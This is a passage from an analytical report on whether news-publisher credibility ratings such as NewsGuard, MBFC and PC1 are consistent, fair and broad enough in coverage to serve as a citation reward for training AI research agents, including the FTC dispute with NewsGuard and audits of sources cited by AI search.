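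In simulations, Lin and colleagues' method recovered deliberately hidden ratings and PC1 scores fairly well. Giving more weight to prominent sites also hardly changed the correlations. These results suggest that PC1 is a stable summary of what the raters think, but they can't show whether the raters are right.

### Same order, different levels

Two raters can put publishers in the same order and still disagree about which are acceptable. When Lin and colleagues applied NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 to each set of ratings, 80% of the domains rated by the fact-checkers fell below it, compared with 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes.

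Part of that gap comes from the choice of sites. The fact-checkers' 60 sites were 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 producers of fake news, so a high failure rate was likely. The free Ad Fontes ratings mostly cover good outlets. Comparing scores for the same site is a better test of how strict each rater is, and Lin and colleagues give some examples. NewsGuard allowed them to publish only five of its scores, so the table marks some as withheld.

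| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser | Iffy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 |
| *USA Today* | withheld | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |
| *HuffPost* | withheld | 0.83 | none | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Common Dreams | withheld | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 1 |
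| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0 |
| whatdoesitmean.com | withheld | 0.11 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

With the gate's cut-off at 0.60, a report that cites only Fox News would pass by 0.01 on Ad Fontes's scores and fail on the other four numerical scales. One that cites only the *Chicago Tribune* would fail on the fact-checkers' scores and pass easily on the rest. A designer who switches rating sets would therefore need to choose the cut-off again. Setting it at a percentile, such as the lowest fifth of domains, wouldn't solve the problem, because the percentile depends on which sites the organisation chose to rate.

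The Iffy column has a more basic flaw, which is that it treats every unlisted domain as fully reliable. Iffy is a blocklist, so Lin and colleagues gave 0 to the 1,388 domains on it and 1 to the remaining 10,132. The site whatdoesitmean.com gets 0.11 from MBFC and 0 from the fact-checkers and Lasser's lists, but 1 in the Iffy column because Iffy doesn't list it. The site's PC1 is still low, at 0.15, because the other sources outweigh the error. A reward built on Iffy alone would have no other sources to correct such errors.

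The raters sometimes disagree about which of two sites is more credible, as well as about how credible each one is. MBFC gives Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 0.75 and Fox News 0.58, while the fact-checkers give them 0.03 and 0.48. No choice of cut-off could reconcile these rankings. The sites' PC1 scores are almost equal, at 0.54 and 0.53, so a designer who looked only at this aggregate would not see how sharply the raters disagreed.

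### Agreement among well-rated publishers

A high correlation over all domains can coexist with almost no agreement about the good ones. Suppose each rater's score is a site's real quality plus an error of the rater's own, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If real quality varies across the whole web with a standard deviation of 0.30, the correlation between two raters is:

0.30² / (0.30² + 0.15²) = 0.80

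Among respectable publishers alone, real quality might vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The same raters making the same errors would then correlate at 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.15²) = 0.10. The correlation would be lower because the sites differ less, so errors make up most of the difference between scores, even though the raters judge each site as accurately as before.

The published examples fit this pattern for one pair of raters. Lin and colleagues list 20 domains with completed scores from every source except NewsGuard. The MBFC and fact-checker scores correlate at about 0.76 across all 20. Eight of the domains have a PC1 of 0.75 or more: Reuters, AFP, the *Economist*, *USA Today*, the *Chicago Tribune*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Guardian*. The correlation among these eight is about −0.47, so the sites that MBFC rates higher tend to be the ones the fact-checkers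 rate lower.

This result is only an illustration, because Lin and colleagues picked the 20 domains as examples and some of the fact-checkers' values are imputed. It also depends on which two rating sets are compared. MBFC and Ad Fontes correlate at about +0.87 over the same eight domains. A proper test would use the original ratings from every set to calculate the correlations among well-rated domains, but Lin and colleagues report correlations only for the full range.

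Disagreement between rating sets matters for training because GRPO compares reports with one another. Suppose two reports are identical except that one takes its facts from the *New York Times* and the other from the *Chicago Tribune*. The first report scores 0.42 higher on the fact-checkers' ratings, the second scores 0.09 higher on Ad Fontes's, and the two tie on MBFC's. The choice of rating set would therefore determine which report the training reinforces, and with PC1 the outcome would depend on a difference of 0.01. If an agent already avoids hoax sites, many of its training comparisons could be of this kind. A low gate would avoid the problem.

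### Earlier studies that found less agreement

Two earlier comparisons found less agreement. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020), in *Higher Ground?*, collected five lists of fake-news sites that researchers had used to study the 2016 US election. Almost half of the domains appeared on only one list, and 5.7% appeared on all five. For each pair of lists, the team divided the number of domains on both lists by the number on at least one. The result ranged from 0.08, for MBFC and a list from the news site Daily Dot, to 0.48.

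Lin and colleagues reasonably object that this measures overlap rather than agreement. A site may be missing from a list because nobody reviewed it, and Bozarth and colleagues found that most of the lists were more likely to include popular sites. But anyone who uses such a list in a reward treats unlisted sites as approved, as the Iffy column does, so low overlap would matter in practice whatever its cause.

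Bozarth and colleagues then measured those effects in about a million tweets that linked to news sites. Depending on the list, fake news made up from about 2% to more than 40% of the links. Most of the discrepancy came from sites of mixed accuracy, which some lists include and others leave out. Removing those sites narrowed the range to between 1.3% and 20.1%. Trends were more consistent than levels, with the share of fake news rising during the general election campaign whichever list the team used.

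The other study, Mensio and Alani's *News Source Credibility in the Eyes of Different Assessors* (2019), converted six sets of assessments to a scale from −1 to +1. On average, an assessor had covered only 28% of the sites on another's list. NewsGuard, MBFC and Web of Trust, a service that collects ratings from the public, agreed closely with one another, although Web of Trust rated the financial blog Zero Hedge 90% trustworthy and NewsGuard gave it an entirely negative score. Other pairs shared so few sites that comparing them meant almost nothing. For example, the strong disagreement between the International Fact-Checking Network and a list called OpenSources came from a single site, the *Weekly Standard*.

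Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement in this study to its use of less credible and non-expert ratings. That explains Zero Hedge but not the overall pattern, because the public's ratings were among those that agreed, and many of the disagreements involved OpenSources, which a team of experts had compiled.

The agreement within that group may also be weaker than it looks. Mensio and Alani used cosine similarity, which, unlike a correlation, does not subtract each rater's average first. If one rater gives two sites 0.9 and 0.5 and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9, the cosine similarity is 0.85, even though the raters rank the sites in opposite orders. Raters who give mostly positive scores will look similar on this measure almost regardless of how they rank sites.

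### Two organisations compared criterion by criterion

A total score can't show why two raters differ. In *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022) compared individual criteria used by NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that rates the risk of disinformation, for 31 Italian news sites. They had helped GDI assess these sites and held a licence for NewsGuard's ratings. They counted a site as reliable if it scored at least 60 with NewsGuard or at least 50 with GDI.

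NewsGuard and GDI agreed on 24 of the 31 sites, or 77%. Both passed 20 and both failed 4, while NewsGuard passed the other 7 and GDI failed them. Because NewsGuard passed so many sites, two unrelated raters with the same pass rates would have agreed on about 61% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.42. Since every disagreement went the same way, GDI may simply have been stricter, and the two could still rank the sites in a similar order.

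Pratelli and Petrocchi then matched each NewsGuard criterion to the GDI criteria with similar definitions and counted the sites that received the same verdict.

| NewsGuard criterion | Points | Same verdict from GDI |
|---|---|---|
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | 100% |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | 97% |
| Presents information responsibly | 18 | 94% |
| Names authors | 5 | 84% |
| Does not repeatedly publish false content | 22 | 71% |
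| Corrects errors | 12.5 | 52% |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | 32% |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 | 23% |
| Names those in charge | 5 | 16% |

This pattern is surprising, because anyone can look for an ownership statement, while judging whether a headline misleads takes skill. Pratelli and Petrocchi also found it odd. They suggest that the reviewers' instructions or backgrounds may have differed, since computer scientists did the GDI work and journalists may have done NewsGuard's. The two organisations also looked at the sites at different times, and the definitions of some matched criteria only partly overlap.

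The high figures at the top of the table may be weaker evidence of careful rating than they seem. If nearly all of these fairly prominent sites had acceptable headlines, two raters would agree about headlines most of the time even if neither was careful. Pratelli and Petrocchi do not give the pass rates needed to check this.

The row on false content is the most relevant to a citation reward. It carries the most points, and GDI has no close equivalent. One of the criteria that Pratelli and Petrocchi matched to it is whether another reliable outlet covered the same event. Such coverage may be some evidence of accuracy, but this criterion would also count against an outlet that broke a true story. The two organisations can therefore give a site similar totals after checking different things about its accuracy.

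A designer who bought NewsGuard's results for each criterion could leave out the four criteria with the least agreement, which are worth 32.5 of the 100 points. The remaining criteria mostly concern what a site publishes rather than what it discloses about itself.

### How the choice of ratings changed a finding about Google

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives a practical example of the effect that small disagreements between ratings can have. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the team ran 55,393 trending searches from the United States and collected 7,583 AI Overviews, which are Google's AI-written summaries, with 61,212 citations. They compared the PC1 scores of the cited sites with those of the ordinary links on the same results page.

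The cited sites had an average PC1 of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary links. Social media seems to explain part of the gap. Half of the ordinary links but only 14% of the citations led to platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, and Facebook has a PC1 of just 0.41.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other measures: MBFC's factual reporting ratings, Lasser's scores, and a reliability estimate based on hyperlinks between news sites, from *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues, 2024). Each time, they used only links that both PC1 and the alternative covered, so that differences in coverage couldn't affect the result. A positive gap in the table means the AI Overviews cited the more credible sites.

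| Alternative measure | Gap by PC1 | Gap by the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC | +0.133 | +0.106 |
| Lasser | +0.008 | +0.013 |
| Hyperlinks | +0.005 | −0.007 |

The PC1 gap shrinks from 0.133 to 0.008 or less when the links are limited to those that Lasser's scores or the hyperlink measure also cover. The average PC1 of the ordinary links is much higher in these two samples, at 0.83 and 0.79, probably because the big social platforms have dropped out. Among the mostly respectable sites that remain, AI Overviews and ordinary links score almost the same, and which scores higher depends on the measure. The −0.007 difference is too small to distinguish from zero, so it doesn't show that Google's summaries cite worse sites. But it suggests that a PC1 difference of 0.005 may reflect only how the score was built. The two measures that agree with PC1 are weak confirmation because, as Xu and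 colleagues point out, PC1 was partly derived from the same rating sources.

The comparison also depends on how the ordinary links are weighted. Using PC1, Xu and colleagues found that the citations in the AI summary scored 0.037 lower than the first ordinary link, 0.017 lower than the first three, and 0.110 higher than the whole page of links. A person who reads only the top result would therefore see a slightly better-rated source than the average citation in the summary.

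*The Rise of AI Search* earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that AI Overviews cite less credible sites than traditional search does. Xu and colleagues note that it used MBFC's broad categories, which can hide differences between sites in the same class. It also merged MBFC's medium and low tiers into one "low credibility" group, a cut-off effect of the kind described above. But Xu and colleagues still found that AI Overviews cite more credible sites when they used MBFC ratings themselves, so the switch from MBFC to PC1 can't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different searches at different times.

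The team also checked 98,020 claims from the overviews against the cited pages. The pages didn't support 11% of the claims, although in some of those cases the team couldn't read the page or the page had changed. Xu and colleagues report that source quality and summary accuracy were largely independent.

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Lin and colleagues argue that if experts with different criteria rank sites similarly, the differences between sites may be real. This argument is persuasive for the highest- and lowest-rated sites. MBFC, Ad Fontes and Lasser's lists all put Infowars and Natural News near the bottom, and the content of those sites explains this better than any shared prejudice would.

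The argument is weaker for sites in the middle and near the top, because the raters are not independent. Iffy takes its list from MBFC, and Lasser's scores merge other organisations' lists. In Bozarth and colleagues' comparison, the two most similar lists were one from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and an academic list that had absorbed it. Raters also draw on the same fact checks. MBFC counts failed fact checks, and NewsGuard's criterion on false content counts stories that its own journalists or others have found to be false. One widely reported fact check can therefore lower a site's rating in both sets. That fact check is good evidence against the site, but treating the two ratings as separate evidence counts it twice.

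Raters also share ideas about what a trustworthy site looks like. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) describes a study in which researchers observed and interviewed readers and experts as they judged news sites. The participants used eleven criteria, and NewsGuard's list covers seven of them. If several organisations give marks for named authors and a disclosed owner, their scores will correlate whether or not such sites publish fewer errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias all the sources share would carry over into their aggregate.

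Assessments made for a different purpose agree less. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources and judge whether each is reliable enough to cite, which is closer to what a research agent needs than a rating meant for news readers. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) found that MBFC's credibility ratings align only weakly with that list. MBFC covered 272 of the list's 1,156 sources, and the editors rate MBFC as generally unreliable. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since Wikipedia's editors have their own biases and oversights.

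A direct test would have people check random pages from many domains without knowing the publisher, then compare the error rates with the ratings. Mensio and Alani ran a less direct test, comparing site ratings with the verdicts of eight fact-checking organisations. NewsGuard's ratings never conflicted with the verdicts of any of the eight. However, six of the eight had checked claims from 27 sites or fewer, and fact-checkers choose claims that already look doubtful, so their verdicts are weak evidence about a site's ordinary pages.

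Researchers who use the ratings often acknowledge this limit. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media, cites NewsGuard's consistency with other rating sets to support NewsGuard's scores, but says that the scores do not measure the factual accuracy of individual articles.

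## Surveys, stability studies and disputes: whether the ratings are fair and durable

If publisher ratings favour one political side, an agent rewarded with them will learn to favour it too. American conservatives accuse raters, particularly NewsGuard, of such a bias. The dispute is about why right-leaning outlets score lower on average.

### The charge of bias and the reply

The most powerful critic is Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In a November 2024 post, he accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts "to censor the speech of conservative and independent media", and he defends that post in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. A month after the post, he wrote that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets.

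NewsGuard gives the website of Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, a score of 20 out of 100. In WTOP News' *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), Newsmax's spokesman says that Steven Brill started NewsGuard "to target conservative media and get ad agencies to deny them advertising revenue", and calls Brill a Democratic activist and donor. Brill's co-founder, Gordon Crovitz, is a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*.

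Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, extends the complaint to AI. NewsGuard announced in February 2023 that it would license its ratings to AI companies. Sibarium objects that NewsGuard rates Chinese propaganda as more reliable than many American news sources.

NewsGuard replies that its criteria concern journalistic practice and ignore politics. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against the FTC, the company points out that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than *Daily Kos*. It adds that, within months of each other, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias in their favour. Complaints from both sides don't prove that a rater is neutral, and three pairs chosen by the company are weak evidence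 of how it rates conservative and liberal outlets on average.

The scores are more informative. Truthdig's *Trump's FTC Wages War on Media Criticism* repeats six scores that the *Wall Street Journal* listed in an editorial about the case. A total doesn't show which criteria a site failed, but a reader can often work out whether it passed the two with the most points, 22 and 18, because all the others are worth multiples of 2.5. Fox News's 69.5, for example, is possible only if the site passed the 22-point criterion and failed the 18-point one. The last two columns of the table are worked out this way and assume that NewsGuard's current weights applied.

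| Outlet | NewsGuard score | False content (22 points) | Responsible presentation (18 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *National Review* | 92.5 | Pass | Pass |
| CNN | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Fox News | 69.5 | Pass | Fail |
| MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) | 49.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Newsmax | 20 | Fail | Fail |
| Xinhua (Chinese state news agency) | 7.5 | Fail | Fail |

A conservative magazine has the highest score, so leaning right does not by itself prevent a high score. But NewsGuard's favorite comparison, Fox News against MSNBC, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two have the same results on both of the most heavily weighted criteria. Fox's 20-point lead comes entirely from criteria that carry less weight, such as corrections, headlines and disclosure.

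*Friends as Sensors* gives the NewsGuard scores of outlets that Twitter users linked to around the 2024 US election. Among randomly chosen users, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets scored between 80 and 100, and the middle half of links to right-leaning outlets scored between 30 and 69.5. Among the better-connected accounts that these users retweeted, the ranges were 87.5 to 100 and 20 to 69.5. These figures count links, so a popular outlet counts many times. The upper value of 69.5 may reflect Fox News alone, which has that score in the table.

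By the same arithmetic, a site that scores exactly 20 or 30 must have failed both of the heaviest criteria, and one that scores 80 or 87.5 must have passed both. So the gap comes not only from missing ownership pages or bylines but at least partly from NewsGuard's judgements about what sites publish, which are the judgements its critics dispute.

Other raters also give many right-leaning sites low scores. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) applied expert ratings compiled by Lin and colleagues to more than 10 million posts from January 2024 on seven social media platforms. Platforms where the news leaned further right had lower average news quality, with a correlation of −0.93 across the seven.

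However, the professional fact-checkers in the earlier comparison were at least as hard on some progressive sites as on some conservative ones. Lin and colleagues show that the fact-checkers gave 0.03 to Common Dreams and 0.10 to Raw Story, both on the left, and 0.14 to Newsmax and 0.18 to Breitbart, both on the right. Hostility to conservatives doesn't easily explain these scores, although four sites are too few to be conclusive.

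### What politically balanced groups of lay people add

Conservative outlets could score lower because raters judge them more harshly for the same conduct, or because they publish more falsehoods. One way to separate these explanations is to ask ordinary people, drawn equally from the left and the right, which outlets they trust. If the experts' low scores came mainly from liberal prejudice, this balanced group should rate conservative outlets much closer to liberal ones.

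Mosleh and colleagues, however, cite surveys that found an "extremely high correlation" between the ratings of politically balanced groups and those of professional fact-checkers and NewsGuard. When researchers used the balanced groups' ratings instead of experts' to score the news that people shared on Twitter, on Facebook and in survey experiments, conservatives still shared lower-quality sources than liberals. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that ideological bias among fact-checkers is unlikely to explain why right-leaning outlets get lower ratings.

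This is the best evidence against the strong version of the charge, in which the raters invented the gap. It is less effective against a milder version. Suppose that experts agreed perfectly with the public except that they took 0.10 off the score of every conservative outlet. If half the outlets are conservative, quality is the same on both sides, and the public's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, the correlation between the two sets is:

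0.30 / √(0.30² + 0.05²) = 0.99

The 0.05 is the standard deviation that the penalty adds. A correlation can therefore be almost perfect even if every conservative outlet loses ten points out of 100. That loss could move a site from 65 to 55, below NewsGuard's line for reliability. The finding about shared news is more useful here because it concerns the gap directly, but it shows only a similar pattern, which doesn't establish that the gaps are equal in size. A better test would check whether the experts give equal scores to left- and right-leaning outlets that the balanced group trusts equally.

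Lay ratings also measure trust, which isn't the same as accuracy. People may distrust a site because they have never heard of it, or because better-known media have criticised it, and the experts may have read the same criticism. Averaging also hides disagreement. An outlet that everyone rates about 0.5 can have the same average as one that gets 0.9 from one party and 0.1 from the other, so citing either would earn the same reward.

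The gap would affect how an agent covers politics even if it is entirely deserved. If a user asks what conservatives think of a new law, a conservative outlet is often the best source, whatever its record on other subjects. A designer could leave out the rating when a report cites an outlet only for that outlet's own opinions, but a judge model would have to recognise those citations.

### How ratings change over time

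A rating is useful for training only if it changes when the outlet does and otherwise stays the same. NewsGuard says it refreshes its ratings regularly and tracks changes in content and ownership, but it doesn't say in its public description how long an update usually takes.

NewsGuard scored Fox News at 57 in the September 2022 data that Lin and colleagues used, and at 69.5 in the 2026 editorial. The increase moved Fox from unreliable to credible with exceptions, and from failing to passing a gate set at 60. By the arithmetic above, both scores include the 22 points for false content and neither includes the 18 for responsible presentation, so the gain of 12.5 must have come from criteria worth fewer points. Fox might have passed one more criterion worth 12.5, such as correcting errors, or two smaller ones about disclosure. The scores alone can't show whether Fox changed its practices or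 NewsGuard judged the same practices differently.

Because MBFC counts failed fact checks over five years, its ratings lag behind changes in an outlet's accuracy. If an outlet stopped publishing falsehoods today, its old failures could count against it until 2031 unless it corrected them. An outlet that got worse would lose marks sooner, but only after fact-checkers had noticed and MBFC had reviewed it again.

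Researchers' compilations do not update unless somebody rebuilds them. Lin and colleagues published the PC1 scores in September 2023, and Xu and colleagues applied them to Google's AI Overviews in the spring of 2026. Lin and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation regularly, partly because a falling score could be an early sign that a site is starting to publish fake news.

Training adds a further delay, because the model learns its preferences from the ratings in force at the time and may stay in use long after some of those ratings have changed. A developer could correct this by looking up current ratings when the agent searches, but that would be a filter on search results, not a training reward.

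Publishers can also escape a low rating by changing domains. NewsGuard says it monitors this "domain-hopping", but a new domain has no rating until the rater identifies it. If a reward skips unrated domains or counts them as 0.5, a publisher rated 0.1 would be better off at a new domain than at its old one.

### The dispute with the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's case is about advertising. Agencies place clients' advertisements on thousands of sites, and many use lists of sites considered unsafe for a brand. On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena, for documents going back to the company's founding in 2018, including its ratings, methods and customers' names. Ferguson describes it as one of seventeen demands in an investigation into whether agencies and advertisers had illegally agreed to use such lists to withhold advertising.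 He argues that this shows the FTC did not single NewsGuard out for its opinions.

The FTC also reviewed a $13.5 billion merger between two of the largest agencies, Omnicom and IPG, and approved it in September 2025 with a condition. According to the FTC (2025), the condition "eliminates Omnicom’s ability to deny advertising dollars" to publishers over political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client asks for it. NewsGuard says that the FTC widened the condition after lobbying by Newsmax. The final version also covers viewpoints on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", which is roughly what NewsGuard rates.

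NewsGuard sued on February 6, 2026, arguing that the FTC is punishing it for speech protected by the First Amendment, and that this would be unconstitutional even if the ratings were biased. It says it had already handed over more than 40,000 pages, and that its legal costs were approaching 30% of its revenue from services that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. It says it has less than 0.1% of the market for those services.

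In March the FTC refused to withdraw the demand. Ferguson wrote that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation, that his earlier statements only described enforcement priorities, and that NewsGuard had not claimed to have changed anything it published as a result.

A month later the FTC and eight states sued three more agencies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which settled immediately. The FTC alleges, according to Legal Newsline's *FTC takes action against ad giants for avoiding certain sites*, that the agencies adopted a common standard that relied on organisations such as NewsGuard to identify misinformation, and so stopped competing over how to protect their clients' brands. In the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), WPP admitted no wrongdoing but agreed for ten years not to use lists based on a third party's journalistic standards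 to direct advertising, unless a client expressly asks for one. The FTC has since reached a similar settlement with Havas, so all "Big Six" agencies are now under such orders.

The FTC dropped its demand to NewsGuard on April 16, saying that the settlements had made the records unnecessary. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, NewsGuard answered that the settlements harmed it further by cutting it off from more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich then denied NewsGuard's request for a preliminary injunction because the company had not shown irreparable harm, but she allowed it to ask again.

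NewsGuard appealed. The FTC answered that neither the withdrawn demand nor the merger terms caused such harm (Perlman, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. No Harm From Dropped NewsGuard Probe*). The appeal judges pressed NewsGuard's lawyer on the same point on October 6 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). The court seems not to have ruled by early December.

The outcome was different for Media Matters, a liberal group that had received a similar demand from the FTC. It won an injunction against the demand in August 2025. Mondaq reports that the FTC settled with the group in May 2026, withdrawing the demand and promising not to issue a comparable one.

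The courts in these proceedings are considering what the government may do to a company whose opinions it dislikes, and will not decide whether the ratings are accurate. In a similar earlier case, Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued NewsGuard for defamation, and a federal court dismissed the suit in 2025 because the ratings were protected editorial opinion. Calling the ratings opinion is a strong legal defence, but a citation reward would treat them as measurements.

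The orders apply to buying advertising, so they don't stop an AI developer from training on ratings. But if several leading developers agreed to use one rating set, a publisher that lost traffic might accuse them of a boycott, much as the FTC accused the agencies. A developer that chose its ratings on its own would be safer. Politicians have also pressured NewsGuard's partners directly. According to NewsGuard, Senator Ted Cruz publicly pressed Microsoft to renounce its support for the company.

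### Who may publish the scores

The research terms for Lin and colleagues allowed them to publish only five scores and no aggregates. Commercial licences may differ, but if their terms were similar, a developer could release the reward's formula and code without being able to release the table of scores, which others would need to reproduce the training.

Even a training log could breach such terms. If the log shows each report's source score, a report that cites only one domain reveals that domain's rating. Averaging the ratings of several domains protects them only slightly better. Suppose three reports cite domains A and B, B and C, and A and C, with average ratings of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. Algebra then gives 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.5 for C. To avoid a breach, the developer would have to withhold the source scores, publish only rounded versions, or negotiate permission.

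Auditors would face the same restriction. An outsider who suspects that a reward disfavours conservative outlets would want to see each outlet's score next to its political leaning. An individual can subscribe to NewsGuard for $4.95 a month and look up a few sites, but checking thousands of citations requires the licensed data, preferably from the same date as the training run. Summaries may be easier to publish, since *Friends as Sensors* reports averages and quartiles of NewsGuard scores by political leaning. They could reveal a gap, but they would not let a publisher contest a particular score.

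A developer could instead use PC1, which anyone can download, although many of its values are estimated. Or the developer could train on NewsGuard's data and report how often the agent cites sources with high PC1 scores. Outsiders could then check that figure, but not the reward itself.

A licence also leaves the supplier in control of the reward. NewsGuard could change its criteria or prices, and a court case or the loss of a group of customers could threaten its business. A developer that wants to retrain the same agent in two years should therefore negotiate the right to keep a dated copy of the scores.

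### What publishers and raters would gain

NewsGuard gives publishers a chance to fix problems before it issues a rating, and says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their transparency or credibility practices as a result. That is about 16% of the 12,765 sites it has rated, so some publishers do respond. But the figure combines transparency with credibility, so a site that added an ownership page would count the same as one that stopped publishing false stories.

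The easiest points to gain are the 25 for disclosure, which a site gets by naming its owner, the people in charge and its authors, and by labelling advertising. These points could raise a site that fails both of the heaviest criteria from 35 to 60, so that NewsGuard no longer calls it unreliable, even though its articles are no more accurate. In a reward with a gate at 0.6, reports that relied on the site would then get full credit for support instead of none.

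Disclosure has some value in itself, because it tells readers who is behind a site and gives them somebody to complain to. It may also be a good sign of quality at present because few publishers fake it. If research agents sent readers and income to sites with high scores, more publishers would invent a masthead, and disclosure would become a somewhat less reliable sign of quality. Using only the criteria about content would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a publisher can also post a corrections policy that it rarely follows.

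Publishers can also put pressure on the rater instead of changing their own practices. Newsmax competes with other conservative outlets for advertising, and NewsGuard says Newsmax spent years urging Republican politicians and regulators to act against the rating company. If ratings influenced what many agents cite, low-rated publishers would have more reason to lobby or sue.

The rater's own incentives would change too. NewsGuard does not charge publishers for ratings, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its income comes from customers, and AI companies are already an important group of them. Some AI companies also pay publishers for content and might prefer that those publishers' scores did not fall. A rater under political pressure might also find it easier to be lenient with large, litigious outlets than with small ones. There is no sign in these documents that NewsGuard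 has favored either kind of publisher, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if they could not publish the scores and compare them over time.

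## Audits of cited sources: how many have a rating at all

A publisher rating can affect training only when an agent cites a rated domain. Several research teams have checked the sources that AI systems and search engines cite against the lists of MBFC, NewsGuard or PC1. In nearly all of these audits, most citations had no rating.

The share of citations that have a rating can differ widely from the share of cited domains that do. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 citations, 30 to Reuters and 70 to 70 different specialist sites that nobody has rated. The ratings cover 30% of the citations but only one of the 71 domains, or 1.4%. The first figure measures how much of the agent's current evidence a reward could score, while the second indicates how much of the web it might turn to has no rating.

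### What share the raters cover

For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo took 11,372 English queries from collections of real searches and ran them as if from 243 countries. MBFC, which rated about 9,200 active sources, had a rating for 18.7% of the references in Google's AI Overviews and 20.8% of the ordinary results. Such low coverage is unsurprising because MBFC rates news media and most of the queries were about technology, general knowledge, business or lifestyle.

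Most of the references to unrated domains led to popular sites. About 76.7% of all the AI Overview references led to domains on a list of the million most popular, compiled by the network company Cisco. Only 18.7% led to domains with an MBFC rating, so at least 58% (76.7 − 18.7) led to popular domains without one. Rating more small news sites would therefore do little to close the gap. The finding by Aral and colleagues that AI Overviews cite less credible sites also applies only to the rated links, about a fifth of the total.

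NewsGuard's coverage was higher in a study of a political subject. Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) collected results from four search engines in the spring of 2024 for *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*. They report the share of results and the share of distinct domains that had an entry in NewsGuard's data.

| Group of results | Results with an entry | Distinct domains with an entry |
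|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 40.1% | 11.8% |
| Germany | 37.6% | 9.9% |
| France | 36.1% | 10.9% |
| Bing | 50.5% | 16.3% |
| Yandex | 44.8% | 16.4% |
| Google | 34.9% | 12.9% |
| Mojeek | 21.4% | 8.9% |

The share of results with a rating is two to four times the share of domains with one, because rated sites appear more often. News sites probably rank higher in searches about a contested political issue than in searches about lifestyle or technology, so the figures don't show that NewsGuard generally covers more than MBFC.

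Some entries have no score, because NewsGuard doesn't score large platforms. The study's counts of results by score imply that about 32% of Google's results had a score, and 90% of those scores were between 80 and 100. Two Google results picked at random would both have scores about 10% of the time, and those scores could differ by more than 20 points in at most about 2% of all pairs. In most comparisons between sources, a reward would therefore depend on how the designer treats unrated domains.

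Rönnback and colleagues consider this coverage more than adequate. That is reasonable for their study, which compared how often search engines return sites known to be unreliable. Using the ratings as a reward is harder, because the reward also has to score the sources an agent should cite.

PC1 has similar gaps. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared nearly 884,000 articles in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. Domains with a PC1 of 0.6 or more received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Most citations in both encyclopedias had no PC1 score, though the paper does not give the exact share. PC1 therefore covers between 27% and 50% of Wikipedia's citations, and between 21% and 50% of Grokipedia's.

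Uneven coverage in PC1 could produce the six-point gap even if Grokipedia's sources are no worse than Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains include 19 academic domains and 29 mainstream news outlets, while Wikipedia's include 2 academic domains and 40 news outlets. If an encyclopedia replaces a well-rated newspaper with a journal that PC1 omits, its share of highly rated citations falls even though the journal may be a better source. The lists of bad sources are stronger evidence that Grokipedia uses worse sources. Domains that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted account for 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations and 0.04% of Wikipedia's, and Grokipedia cites the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times.

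A developer could also raise coverage by having experts assess only the domains its agent cites most. The 100 most-cited domains account for 30% of Wikipedia's citations and 25% of Grokipedia's. If an agent's citations are similarly concentrated, assessing its top 100 domains could cover a larger share of its citations than MBFC covered in Google's AI Overviews. That coverage might fall during training, however, because the agent may start citing different sites.

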